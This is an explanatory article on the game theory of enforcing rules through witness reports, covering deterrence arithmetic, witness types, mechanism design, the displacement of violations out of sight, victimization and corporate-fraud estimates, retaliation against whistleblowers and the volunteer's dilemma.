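# Paying witnesses to report violations: reward design and the violations nobody reports

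## How enforcement by testimony works

Enforcement by testimony means sanctioning a violation based on a report from someone who knows of it. Criminal courts hear witnesses, tax offices and competition authorities take tips, employers run complaint lines, and online platforms review posts that users flag. The body that decides on the sanction did not see the act, and in the simplest version it learns of the act only if somebody reports it. A violation therefore goes unpunished if nobody saw it or every witness kept quiet. Economists study this arrangement with game theory, in which each party chooses based on what it expects the others to do. They ask which payments, penalties and protections would bring in more true reports without bringing in false ones.

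### The parties and the order of moves

Enforcement by testimony involves three parties. The violator is a person or firm that breaks a rule or is deciding whether to. The enforcer is the body, such as a court, regulator or platform, that receives reports and decides on sanctions. A witness is anyone else who knows of the violation, including the victim and the violator's own partners.

The violator acts first, then the witness, then the enforcer. Pei and Strulovici (2020) model this sequence as a game in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*. A potential offender privately learns how much they would gain from an offence and decides whether to commit it. Each witness then sees whether the offence linked to that witness took place and decides whether to accuse the offender. Finally, a judge convicts or acquits based only on the reports.

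Pei and Strulovici add a condition called "No Conviction Unless Accused", under which the judge must acquit if no witness accuses the defendant. Without it, the game also permits an outcome in which the judge is so sure of guilt beforehand that he convicts whatever the witnesses say, so the defendant offends at every opportunity. They exclude this outcome as a breach of the presumption of innocence. The condition also makes enforcement depend entirely on testimony. Real enforcers often relax it by conducting audits, which are checks made without a prior report, but many rules are enforced by little more than the chance that someone will report a violation.

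In such a game, the judge cannot distinguish a witness who saw an offence and says nothing from one who saw no offence. When an enforcer receives no reports, people may be obeying the rule, or there may have been violations that were unwitnessed (no possible reporter knows of them) or unreported (at least one witness knows of them, but none reports them).

### The chance of a sanction

A violation leads to a sanction only if three things happen in turn. Someone other than the violator and the enforcer must know of the violation (chance w), a report must reach the enforcer (chance r, given a witness), and the enforcer must impose the sanction in response (chance s, given a true report). The chance that a violation ends in a sanction is therefore w × r × s. The three events need not be independent, because r and s are already conditional on the steps before them. If several people know of the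 same violation, r is the chance that at least one of them reports it.

The idea of weighing a sanction by its probability has a standard source in economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, worked with a single probability that covers the discovery of an offence and the apprehension and conviction of the offender. The product w r s splits that probability at the points where testimony can fail. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. With p for the probability of conviction, f for the punishment in money terms, Y for the income from the offence and U for the utility that the offender draws from income, the expected utility is

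$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y).$$

If an offender is indifferent to risk, utility is proportional to money and the expression reduces to Y − pf, so only the product of probability and punishment matters.

In the notation used from here on, g is the gain from a violation over the best lawful alternative, and F is the fine, or the money equivalent of whatever other sanction applies. The violator keeps g in any case and loses F with probability w r s, so the violation is worth g − w r s F. It does not pay if

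$$w\,r\,s\,F \ge g.$$

This is the deterrence condition: the expected sanction is at least as large as the gain. (At exact equality the violator is indifferent, and the convention is to count that as deterrence.)

The examples all use the same numbers. A violation brings a gain of g = 10, and the fine is F = 40. Half of all violations have a witness (w = 0.5), witnesses report 40 per cent of the violations they know of (r = 0.4), and 80 per cent of true reports lead to the fine (s = 0.8). The chance of a fine is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the expected fine is 0.16 × 40 = 6.4. Although the fine is four times the gain, the violator still expects to come out ahead by 3.6.

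Out of 1,000 violations, 840 (84 per cent) lead to no fine. No one witnesses 500 of the 1,000, and witnesses don't report another 300. The enforcer hears of the remaining 200 and imposes the fine in 160 of them. The other 40 reports are true but lead to no fine. The next table raises one factor at a time to its maximum and holds the others fixed.

| Change | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Does the violation pay? |
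|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Every witnessed violation is reported (r = 1) | 0.40 | 16 | No |
| Every violation has a witness (w = 1) | 0.32 | 12.8 | No |
| Every true report leads to a fine (s = 1) | 0.20 | 8 | Yes |

With these numbers, even a flawless court would not deter anyone, because too few cases reach it. Reporting has the most room to improve, and not every witness would have to report, since r = 0.625 is enough to bring the expected fine to 10. Rewards for witnesses are meant to raise r, and monitoring is meant to raise w.

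In theory, a higher fine would also deter the violation. With the chance of a sanction fixed at 0.16, F would have to rise from 40 to 62.5. But the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the other three factors, so if a kind of violation never has a witness, w is zero and no fine deters it.

Becker shows that raising the probability of punishment by a given percentage deters a risk-neutral offender as much as raising its severity by the same percentage. An offender who likes risk responds more to the probability, and one who dislikes risk responds more to the severity. The calculations here assume risk neutrality to keep the arithmetic short, though this is surely wrong for some violators. They also assume that violators know w, r and s, so they don't cover a violator who acts on the mistaken belief that nobody is watching.

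### Four kinds of witness

Witnesses differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose by speaking. They usually lose something, and Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) assumes that whistleblowers suffer a personal loss. How much they lose, and why, depends largely on how they are related to the violation.

A bystander is someone who saw the act or its traces by chance and had no part in it. Bystanders often know only part of what happened. For example, a neighbour may see a truck tipping something into a stream at night but not know what it was or whether the driver had a permit. A bystander gains little from a sanction beyond the satisfaction of seeing the rule upheld, and can lose time, goodwill and sometimes safety by reporting.

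Victims experience the harm directly, but they may not know who caused it, or even that anyone did. Customers of a price-fixing cartel can overpay for years without suspecting it, so they are not witnesses under the definition above. Victims who do know have their own reasons to want a sanction, such as compensation or an end to the abuse. But the violator is often someone they depend on, such as an employer, in which case reporting also puts their job at risk.

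An accomplice usually knows the most about a violation, including who agreed to what and where the records are. He also has the most to lose, since a report exposes him to a sanction and ends his share of the gain. Because accomplices formally count as witnesses, any violation that needs several participants has a w of 1, and only a low r or a low s can protect it.

A paid monitor is a witness appointed to watch for violations, such as an inspector, an internal auditor or a content moderator. Monitors know what their position lets them see, and the enforcer or employer can choose that position. They stand to lose their job and pay, but a violator may offer them more to ignore a violation than they are paid to look for it.

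The four kinds describe a person's relation to one violation, so people in the same office can fall under any of them. If a firm falsifies its overtime records, the clerk who entered the false hours is an accomplice and the worker who lost the pay is a victim. A colleague who noticed the altered sheets is a bystander, and the internal auditor is a paid monitor. An enforcer who receives a tip about the records may not know at first which of them sent it.

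### Reports that can be checked and reports that cannot

A report's value to the enforcer depends on whether the enforcer can later establish that it is true. If a worker reports that a factory buried drums of solvent behind its loading bay, an inspector can dig there. Such a report is verifiable, meaning that the enforcer has at least some chance of checking it. If the worker instead reports that a supervisor demanded a bribe in a closed room, with no recording and no third person present, the enforcer has only one person's word against another's. Many reports fall between these two cases. For example, a worker may name a document that may no longer exist when the inspector arrives.

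Whether a report can be verified depends on what it claims and on the enforcer's means of checking it, and this applies to false reports too. An inspector who finds clean soil exposes the lie about the drums, but the lie about the bribe may never come to light. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses the second situation, in which hard evidence is unavailable and potential complainants differ in their incentives to report truly or falsely.

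An enforcer who cannot check a report can still compare how likely the report would be if it were true with how likely it would be if it were false. Pei and Strulovici measure how informative an accusation is by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the accusation by this ratio gives the odds after it. If an enforcer initially thinks that one supervisor in five takes bribes, the odds of guilt are 1 to 4. If guilty supervisors are accused 40 per cent of the time and innocent ones 4 per cent of the time, the ratio is 10, so an accusation raises the odds to 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71 per cent. If innocent supervisors are instead accused 20 per cent of the time, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability to 33 per cent. An enforcer with a demanding standard of proof will then do nothing about an honest accusation, even though the accuser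 has said the same thing, so false reports lower s for true ones.

False reports also weaken deterrence by exposing law-abiding people to fines. The deterrence condition as written assumes that people who obey the rule are never fined. If a law-abiding person has a 0.05 chance of being fined 40 because of a false report, obeying has an expected cost of 2. The expected fine for violating is 6.4, so breaking the rule adds only 4.4 to what the person expects to pay, and this difference must be at least g to deter the violation.

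### Choosing the rules of the game

Mechanism design is the study of which rules of a game best attain a given objective, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Mechanism design theory*. Ordinary game theory instead takes the rules as given and works out how people will play. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. He defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In enforcement by testimony, the messages are reports or silence, and the outcomes are sanctions for the accused and payments or penalties for witnesses.

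Participants hold information that the designer lacks, and they will withhold or falsify it when that serves them. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the Academy's companion text for the public, illustrates this with the sale of a piano. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller gains by naming more than the piano is worth to her, and the buyer by naming less than it is worth to him, so some sales that would have benefited both never happen. A designer has to expect a little exaggeration even from people of ordinary honesty, because the rule makes it profitable.

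Two requirements recur in the design of such rules. One is the participation constraint, which holds that nobody should end up worse off by taking part, so reporting must leave a witness at least as well off as staying silent. A clerk who would lose 5 by testifying and gain nothing will not testify. The constraint does not apply where a designer can compel people to take part. A court can summon a witness, but only if it knows the witness exists, and in most of the cases that matter here it does not.

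Incentive compatibility is the requirement that each participant does best by telling the truth, given the rules and what the others do. An office that paid 20 for every accusation would violate it, because a clerk who saw nothing would earn more by inventing a theft than by admitting it, although the office would have no trouble getting clerks to participate. Hurwicz's original version requires truth to be each participant's best choice whatever the others say. A weaker version, called Bayesian after the way participants form expectations, requires only that truth be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others and expects them to report. More rules meet the weaker requirement, but a witness then has to rely on the other participants being honest.

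The revelation principle shortens the search through possible arrangements of hotlines, forms, hearings and payments. The Academy's background paper sketches why a simpler mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium of a more elaborate one, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own actions. The simpler mechanism asks all participants directly what they know, then assigns the outcome that their strategies would have produced in the original. Lying would have the same effect as acting in the original mechanism as if they knew something else, which they had no reason to do. A designer can therefore rule out any outcome that no direct and truthful scheme attains.

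The principle guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium of the simpler scheme. There may be other equilibria, and some may be worse. If an enforcer believes only accusations that a second witness supports, each witness may speak because he expects the other to speak, or keep quiet because he expects the other to keep quiet, and the rule does not determine which.

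## Violations that leave no testimony

An enforcer may lack testimony because the witnesses stayed silent or because there were none, and the two cases need different remedies. A silent witness may be afraid or may think that a report would change nothing, and the enforcer can try to change that person's mind with money or protection. If only the violator knows, there is no witness to pay, so the enforcer has to create one or carry out audits. Ways to create a witness include posting an inspector and requiring a second signature on every payment.

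### The limit on what a reward can do

At best, a reward persuades every witness to speak, so that r = 1. The deterrence condition then reduces to w s F ≥ g. In the running example, this gives

$$w \ge \frac{g}{sF} = \frac{10}{0.8 \times 40} = 0.3125.$$

If fewer than about 31 per cent of violations have a witness, no reward for testimony, however large, can make the expected fine as large as the gain from a violation. Above that threshold, the reporting rate needed to deter violations depends on w.

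| Share of violations with a witness (w) | Expected fine if every witness reports | Reporting rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 12.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.3125 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | No rate is high enough |

At w = 0.2, the expected fine is 6.4 even if every witness speaks. It was also 6.4 in the original example, where half of all violations had a witness but most witnesses kept quiet, so a violator has no reason to behave differently in the two cases. The difference matters to the enforcer, because a reward could raise the expected fine to 16 in the original example but cannot raise it above 6.4 here. Even if the court upheld every true report, the expected fine here would rise only to 8.

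The threshold applies to a violator who gains 10, but a reward can still deter some of those who gain less. With w = 0.2, raising r from 0.4 to 1 lifts the expected fine from 2.56 to 6.4, which deters anyone whose gain lies between those two figures. The calculation also holds w fixed. A large enough reward might lead people to look for violations they would otherwise never have noticed. It would then pay for monitoring as well as testimony, and w would rise too.

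### Moving out of sight

Violators partly choose w. A driver dumping waste picks the hour and the stream, and a supervisor who wants a bribe can ask for it in private. Displacement occurs when someone facing a higher risk in one setting moves the violation to another instead of giving it up.

Suppose a violator can act in an open place, where w = 0.5, or in a secluded one, where w = 0.2, and using the secluded place takes time and trouble worth 4. At the original reporting rate of r = 0.4, the expected fine is 6.4 in the open and 2.56 in seclusion. The violation is worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 in the open and 10 − 4 − 2.56 = 3.44 in seclusion, so the violator stays in the open. If a reward then raises r to 0.7 in both places, the expected fine rises to 11.2 in the open, which is more than the gain of 10, but only to 4.48 in seclusion. The violator moves to the secluded place, where the violation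 is still worth 10 − 4 − 4.48 = 1.52.

If 1,000 violators all respond this way, there are still 1,000 violations, but the number reported falls from 200 to 140 because fewer have a witness. An enforcer who judged the reward by the number of reports would think violations had dropped by 30 per cent.

A violator whose cost of using the secluded place exceeds 5.52 would give up the violation instead of moving. If the enforcer offered the reward only for reports from the open place, moving would leave the violator just 0.16 worse off than before. This arithmetic shows that displacement is possible, but not how common it is, which depends on how easily a particular violation can move. A factory cannot hide its chimney, for instance, but it may be able to burn its waste at night.

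### Raising the fine instead

An enforcer who can't raise w could raise F. With w = 0.2 and every witness reporting, the chance of a fine is 0.16, as in the original example, so the fine must again be 62.5. If witnesses still report only 40 per cent of what they know, the fine must be 156.25. A higher fine requires no extra inspectors, but economists have given several reasons for not setting fines as high as possible. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, list some, including differences in offenders' wealth, the effort offenders put into avoidance, and the requirement that punishment reflect the severity of the offence.

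A fine can't take more than the violator has. Someone who owns 50 faces an expected fine of at most 0.16 × 50 = 8, however large a fine the statute sets, and still profits from the violation. The usual remedy is to add a sanction that does not depend on wealth, such as prison or the loss of a licence, or to make employers liable for what their staff do. These help, but prison costs the enforcer money while a fine brings it in, and only some violators have a licence or an employer.

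Avoidance is a problem because a higher fine increases the gain from hiding. If every witness reports, moving from a place with w = 0.5 to one with w = 0.2 saves the violator 0.24 F, which is 9.6 when the fine is 40 and 15 when it is 62.5. The higher fine deters the violation at w = 0.2, so moving there is no longer worthwhile. But if the violator can spend the same 4 to reach a place with w = 0.1, the expected fine is 5 and the violator still has a net gain of 1.

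Higher fines also cost law-abiding people more. If false reports again give a law-abiding person a 0.05 chance of a fine, breaking the rule adds only 0.11 to that chance, so the fine must be about 91 to deter. Each law-abiding person then expects to lose about 4.5. One answer is to require better proof before imposing so large a fine. Suppose that a stricter standard lowers s from 0.8 to 0.6 and the chance of a wrongful fine to 0.01. A violator's chance of a fine is now 0.12, so the difference is still 0.11 and the necessary fine is still about 91, but a law-abiding person's expected loss falls to 0.9. This works only because the stricter standard screens out false reports so well. An enforcer that cannot check reports may lose the true ones along with the false ones.

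The objection about severity concerns people who choose between a smaller violation and a larger one. If the smaller one carries the highest possible fine, they have no reason to hold back from the larger. An enforcer can solve this by raising all the fines and keeping the gaps between them, but only while violators can pay. Suppose a violator owns 100 and can choose a violation worth 10 or a worse one worth 20, each with a 0.16 chance of a fine. With fines of 62.5 and 100, his expected gain is zero from the smaller violation and 4 from the larger, so he commits the larger. If the enforcer cuts the fine for the smaller violation to 30, his expected gain from it rises to 5.2, and he commits that one instead. An enforcer who can't deter the worse act may therefore do better by lowering the fine for the milder one.

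These calculations all assume that s does not depend on F, which may be wrong. Buechel and Muehlheusser cite a 1991 model by Andreoni in which high fines make jurors less likely to convict. If doubling the fine from 40 to 80 halved s, the expected fine at w = 0.2 would still be 6.4. Pei and Strulovici also find that heavier punishment can make accusations less credible. A higher fine therefore works best when violators can pay it, reports can be checked, and w is low but not tiny. At w = 0.01, the fine would have to be 1,250 even if every witness reported.

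### What a count of reports can show

The number of violations reported to the enforcer is the total number of violations multiplied by w r. An enforcer who receives 200 reports may be facing 1,000 violations with one in five reported, or 250 with four in five reported. Changes in the number of reports are just as ambiguous. Suppose w is 0.5 and a reward raises r from 0.4 to 0.6 while deterring a fifth of 1,000 violations. Reports then rise from 200 to 240 even though violations fall to 800.

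Buechel and Muehlheusser study an authority in this position. It pays an inspector to catch offenders but observes only the number caught, not how closely the inspector monitors or how many people offend. Potential offenders do know the chance p that the inspector will catch them. The model is meant for cases such as doping in sport, or a company division that tells headquarters how many breaches of the code of conduct it has found.

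In their simplest example, people's gains from the offence range evenly from 0 to 1 and the fine is 1. Everyone whose gain exceeds p offends, which is a share 1 − p of the population. The inspector catches a fraction p of them, so the share of the population caught is

$$D(p) = p(1-p).$$

If p = 0.2, 80 per cent of people offend and the inspector catches 16 per cent of the population. If p = 0.8, only 20 per cent offend, but the inspector still catches 16 per cent of the population. The paper's title refers to these two cases. Under strict monitoring, few people offend and most of them are caught, so those caught are black sheep, while under lax monitoring they are scapegoats for a much larger number who got away.

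The authority cannot get strict monitoring by paying for detections. The catch is 16 per cent at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so the inspector earns the same at either and prefers p = 0.2, which takes less work. The catch peaks at 25 per cent when p = 0.5, and the inspector can match the catch at any higher p with less work at a lower one. At least half the population therefore offends, however much the authority can pay.

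This is another problem with the proposal to raise the fine. With a fine of F, the share of people who offend is 1 − pF (if pF is at most 1), and the catch peaks at p = 1/(2F). Doubling the fine from 1 to 2 therefore halves the most monitoring the authority can obtain, from 0.5 to 0.25, and half the population still offends. With some other distributions of gains, the loss of monitoring outweighs the higher fine, and deterrence falls.

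These results assume an inspector who cares only about pay and effort. Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider one who dislikes crime, with a loss of β times the share of people who offend and an effort cost of c p². If β exceeds c, the inspector prefers strict monitoring to lax, and the authority can obtain only values of p of at least 0.5. Paying such an inspector a bounty b for each detection backfires, because the inspector's best choice is

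$$p = \frac{b+\beta}{2(b+c)},$$

which falls as b rises. With c = 0.2 and β = 0.3, for example, p is 0.75 without a bounty and 0.625 with a bounty of 0.2. The catch grows from about 19 to 23 per cent of the population, but only because the share who offend grows from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

People who report violations for a living, unlike a witness who comes across one by chance, can manage the crime rate to protect their income, which depends on a continuing supply of violations. To judge their work, an enforcer needs a measure of violations that does not come from them.

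### Estimating what stays hidden

Statisticians can estimate how many crimes with individual victims go unreported by asking people directly. In the United States, the National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of households about crimes they experienced in the previous six months and whether the police learned of them. The latest published reporting shares are for 2024, when the long-standing version of the survey sampled 109,341 people in 69,396 households. Tapp and Coen (2025) estimate in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that the police learned of 48 per cent of 6.7 million violent victimizations and 30 per cent of 13.1 million property victimizations. That leaves roughly 3.5 million violent and 9.1 million property victimizations unreported.

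The shares vary widely by crime. The police learned of 75 per cent of motor vehicle thefts but only 25 per cent of other household thefts, and of 69 per cent of aggravated assaults but 40 per cent of simple ones. The share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46 to 24 per cent in a year, while the share for robbery rose from 42 to 73 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant, but swings that large within a year are hard to believe as changes in victims' behaviour, and the 2024 estimates are less precise than usual because about half the sample received a new questionnaire. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) cites older estimates that 64 to 96 per cent of victims of sexual crimes do not report them.

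The wording of a survey also affects how many crimes it finds. According to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, the new questionnaire produced an estimate of 8.2 million violent victimizations for 2024, 23 per cent more than the old one produced for the same year. For property crime the difference is about 30 per cent, excluding vandalism, which the old total did not include. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*, notes that the gap is generally larger for crimes that more often go unreported. The old survey probably missed many of the violations that the police also missed, in which case it overstated the share of crimes reported to the police.

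The preliminary figures for 2025 also show how a count of reports can differ from an estimate of violations. Truman and Tapp estimate that property victimizations fell by 19 per cent from 2024 to 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which bases its estimates on police agencies' data, shows a fall of 12.4 per cent. Taken at face value, the two figures would mean that people reported a larger share of property crimes in 2025. But the comparison can't establish this, because the survey and the police data use different methods and cover similar but not identical offences (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *BJS releases reports on violent and property crime in the United States*).

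A victim survey measures mainly unreported violations, but only those that respondents know about. It misses price-fixing cartels whose customers suspect nothing and false accounts that shareholders believe. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) use the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, these clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) examined them with unusual suspicion.

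The authors look only at frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assume that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Under these assumptions, the rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients equals the true rate for all companies. The normal chance of detection is then

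$$\Pr(\text{caught} \mid \text{fraud}) = \frac{\text{rate of exposed fraud at other companies}}{\text{rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients}}.$$

In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as the others. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33 per cent of frauds come to light in normal times (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45 per cent). Dividing the rate of detected fraud by this share, they conclude that about 10 per cent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7 to 14 per cent).

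Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound, because the true figure would be higher if the scrutiny missed some frauds at former Andersen clients or if the scandal also led to closer examination of other companies. It is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent, although they cite a study that found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office.

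The frauds in the data are also mostly allegations that companies settled out of court. If suspicion of Andersen led to more unfounded allegations against its former clients, the method would overstate hidden fraud, though the main measure excludes dismissed lawsuits and small settlements. The estimates have also changed since an earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), which put the share of frauds detected at one quarter and the share of fraudulent companies at one in seven.

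The Andersen estimate does not separate frauds that only the perpetrator knew about from frauds that witnesses kept quiet about. However, several people usually handle false accounts, and anyone who knowingly helps prepare them is a witness. Witnesses therefore probably knew about a good part of the hidden two thirds, and a reward could prompt them to report it.

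## Why a witness stays silent

Reporting burdens a witness straight away, while any benefit depends on what the enforcer does next. The witness spends time on statements and interviews however the case ends. Retaliation is likely to be worst if the enforcer rejects the report, because the accused then keeps whatever power he had over the witness. But the witness may lose more income if the report succeeds, because a fine could close the firm that employs them.

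### How sure a witness must be

Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this choice for staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Reporting costs the witness c whatever happens. If managers uphold the report, the witness gains B, and if they reject it, the witness suffers a punishment P. Silence brings neither gain nor loss. With s for the chance that managers uphold the report, reporting is worthwhile if

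$$s(B-c) - (1-s)(P+c) \ge 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$s \ge \frac{P+c}{B+P}.$$

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which reporting is worthwhile. Suppose that a report takes time worth 1 to the witness, success is worth 5, and retaliation after a rejection is a loss of 5. The witness then needs a chance of success of at least 6/10.

| Change | Lowest chance of success at which reporting pays |
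|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Retaliation costs half as much | 0.47 |
| No retaliation | 0.20 |
| Success costs the witness 2 in lost income | 0.75 |
| Retaliation follows upheld reports too | No chance is high enough |

If the witness loses income from the accused, B falls, here from 5 to 3. The last row departs from Ercole's model, which applies punishment only to rejected reports. If the witness faces retaliation whether or not managers reject the report, that retaliation is part of c, which rises to 6. This is more than success is worth to him, so he stays silent even if he is certain that managers will believe him.

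The chance of success, s, therefore affects deterrence in two ways: it determines how many reports lead to a fine and how many witnesses come forward. In the running example (w = 0.5, s = 0.8 and F = 40), the expected fine is 16 if every witness reports. Suppose every witness has a threshold of 0.6 and s falls to 0.55. The expected fine would be 11 if they all still reported, but none of them do, so it is zero.

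### How often witnesses suffer for reporting

Whistleblowers whose stories are public often face retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. In the ranges below, the lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the higher figure also includes cases where the evidence is missing or unclear.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
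|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Beri and Baker also found that fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in 13 of the 18 cases with enough evidence to judge. Doubt that anyone would act on the report did so in 12 of 17. In the formula, the fear corresponds to a high P and the doubt to a low s.

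The sample limits how far the figures apply. Beri and Baker chose the cases at random, but from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases are therefore famous, and in all of them the whistleblower eventually succeeded. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, which could push the sample's rate of retaliation above the rate for ordinary reports. But the sample also leaves out everyone who kept silent for fear of retaliation, and they might have faced worse had they reported. The sample is also small. Even if it were truly random, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent.

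Some punishments for reporting are hard to quantify. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, consultants raised the alarm about deaths among newborn babies. Executives sent them into mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing, according to the public inquiry that Ercole cites.

### Why protection may not be enough

Protection from retaliation lowers P, so more witnesses should be willing to report. Ercole argues that this does not necessarily increase the number of reports that managers uphold, because the outcome usually depends on whether colleagues back the reporter.

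In Ercole's model, one member of staff reports a violation. Each colleague has an imprecise impression of its severity and decides whether to back the report without knowing what the others will do. Managers uphold the report only if the share of colleagues who back it reaches a threshold q. A colleague who backs a successful report earns credit of v for each unit of the violation's severity θ, but spends effort e and suffers harm h because investigators also examine the colleague's own conduct. For example, a nurse who testifies that a ward was unsafe will have to explain what she did while working there. If managers reject the report, a colleague who backed it ends up worse off by D than one who stayed out.

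Colleagues back the report if the violation seems severe enough. A colleague exactly at the dividing line can't tell whether others have a higher or lower impression of the severity, and so treats every level of support from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The chance that support reaches q is then 1 − q. The colleague is indifferent if (1 − q)(vθ − e − h) = qD, which gives the cutoff

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{v}\left[e + h + \frac{q}{1-q}\,D\right].$$

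Suppose v = 1, e = 1, h = 4, D = 3 and managers want half the colleagues to back a report. The cutoff is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. If impressions are fairly accurate, nobody backs a report of a violation with severity 6, and managers reject it. The punishment P is not in the formula, so protecting the reporter leaves the cutoff at 8. An amnesty for colleagues who testify would remove h and lower the cutoff to 4, so colleagues would back the same report.

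With the earlier numbers, removing retaliation lowers the reporter's own threshold from 0.6 to 0.2. A witness who puts the chance of success at 0.3 now reports, but colleagues don't get involved and managers reject the report, so reports increase without any increase in the number upheld. This happens only if the witness overestimates the chance of success. By Ercole's formula, a witness who knows that managers will reject the report stays silent even with full protection, because reporting still costs c. But someone who values speaking up for its own sake might still report, and Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 per cent of their cases.

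Ercole applies the argument to the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which made it automatically unfair to dismiss British workers for certain disclosures. The Act lowers P but doesn't change h. Making managers liable for ignoring reports has a different weakness, since managers have little to fear if rejected reports rarely come to light. Ercole supports this theory with public inquiries that found similar failures about once a decade, but doesn't test it on counts of upheld reports.

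Rejections can also make later reports less credible. Suppose a new manager thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent or only 20 per cent of the reports at a hospital are genuine, and believes that her predecessors investigated half of them. The hospital marks a report as unsubstantiated unless an investigation finds it genuine. The chance of that mark is 0.6 if most reports are genuine and 0.9 if most are not, so each mark multiplies the odds that most reports are genuine by two thirds. After three of them, she puts the chance that the next report is genuine at 34 per cent instead of 50, even if her predecessors investigated none of the three. A manager who had rejected those reports herself would know how little the marks meant. Ercole therefore blames this loss of credibility on rapid turnover among managers.

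### When somebody else could report

Colleagues in the hospital model hold back because they fear that too few others will join them. If a single report is enough, witnesses may instead hold back because they expect someone else to report. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game. Each of n witnesses gains b if at least one of them reports, and anyone who reports loses k, which is less than b. A lone witness would report, but when there are two or more, each would prefer to leave it to another.

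The game has n equilibria in which one particular witness reports and the rest stay silent, but as Diekmann (1993) notes, witnesses usually can't reach one of these without coordination. If they can't agree on who should go, and all behave alike, each stays silent with some probability q. Reporting brings b − k for certain. Silence brings b unless the other n − 1 witnesses are silent too, so it is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. Witnesses choose at random only if the two are equal, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ = k/b, or

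$$q = \left(\frac{k}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The chance that nobody reports is qⁿ. If reporting costs a quarter of what each witness gains from it, the results are as follows.

| Witnesses | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 21.4% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports rises towards k/b, which is 25 per cent here. Each witness after the first therefore makes the violator slightly safer, though without the first nobody could report. The witnesses don't benefit from each other's presence, since each expects b − k, the same as a lone witness who reports.

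*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when witnesses can share the burden, so that several may volunteer but only one has to act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that if witnesses can see what the others do, each must decide how long to wait. Waiting is better than permanent silence, but evidence may disappear in the meantime. An employer can avoid the problem by giving one person the duty to report, which selects one of the equilibria that witnesses can't reach unaided. Lowering k through a reward or a shorter form also helps. If k falls to a twentieth of b, the chance that none of five witnesses reports drops from 17.7 to 2.4 per cent.

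### What bystanders do

Diekmann connects his result with diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané proposed in 1968 to explain why people often fail to help in an emergency when others are present. In their experiments and many later ones, a person in a group was less likely to help than a person alone. The middle column of the table shows the same pattern, with each witness more likely to stay silent as the group grows.

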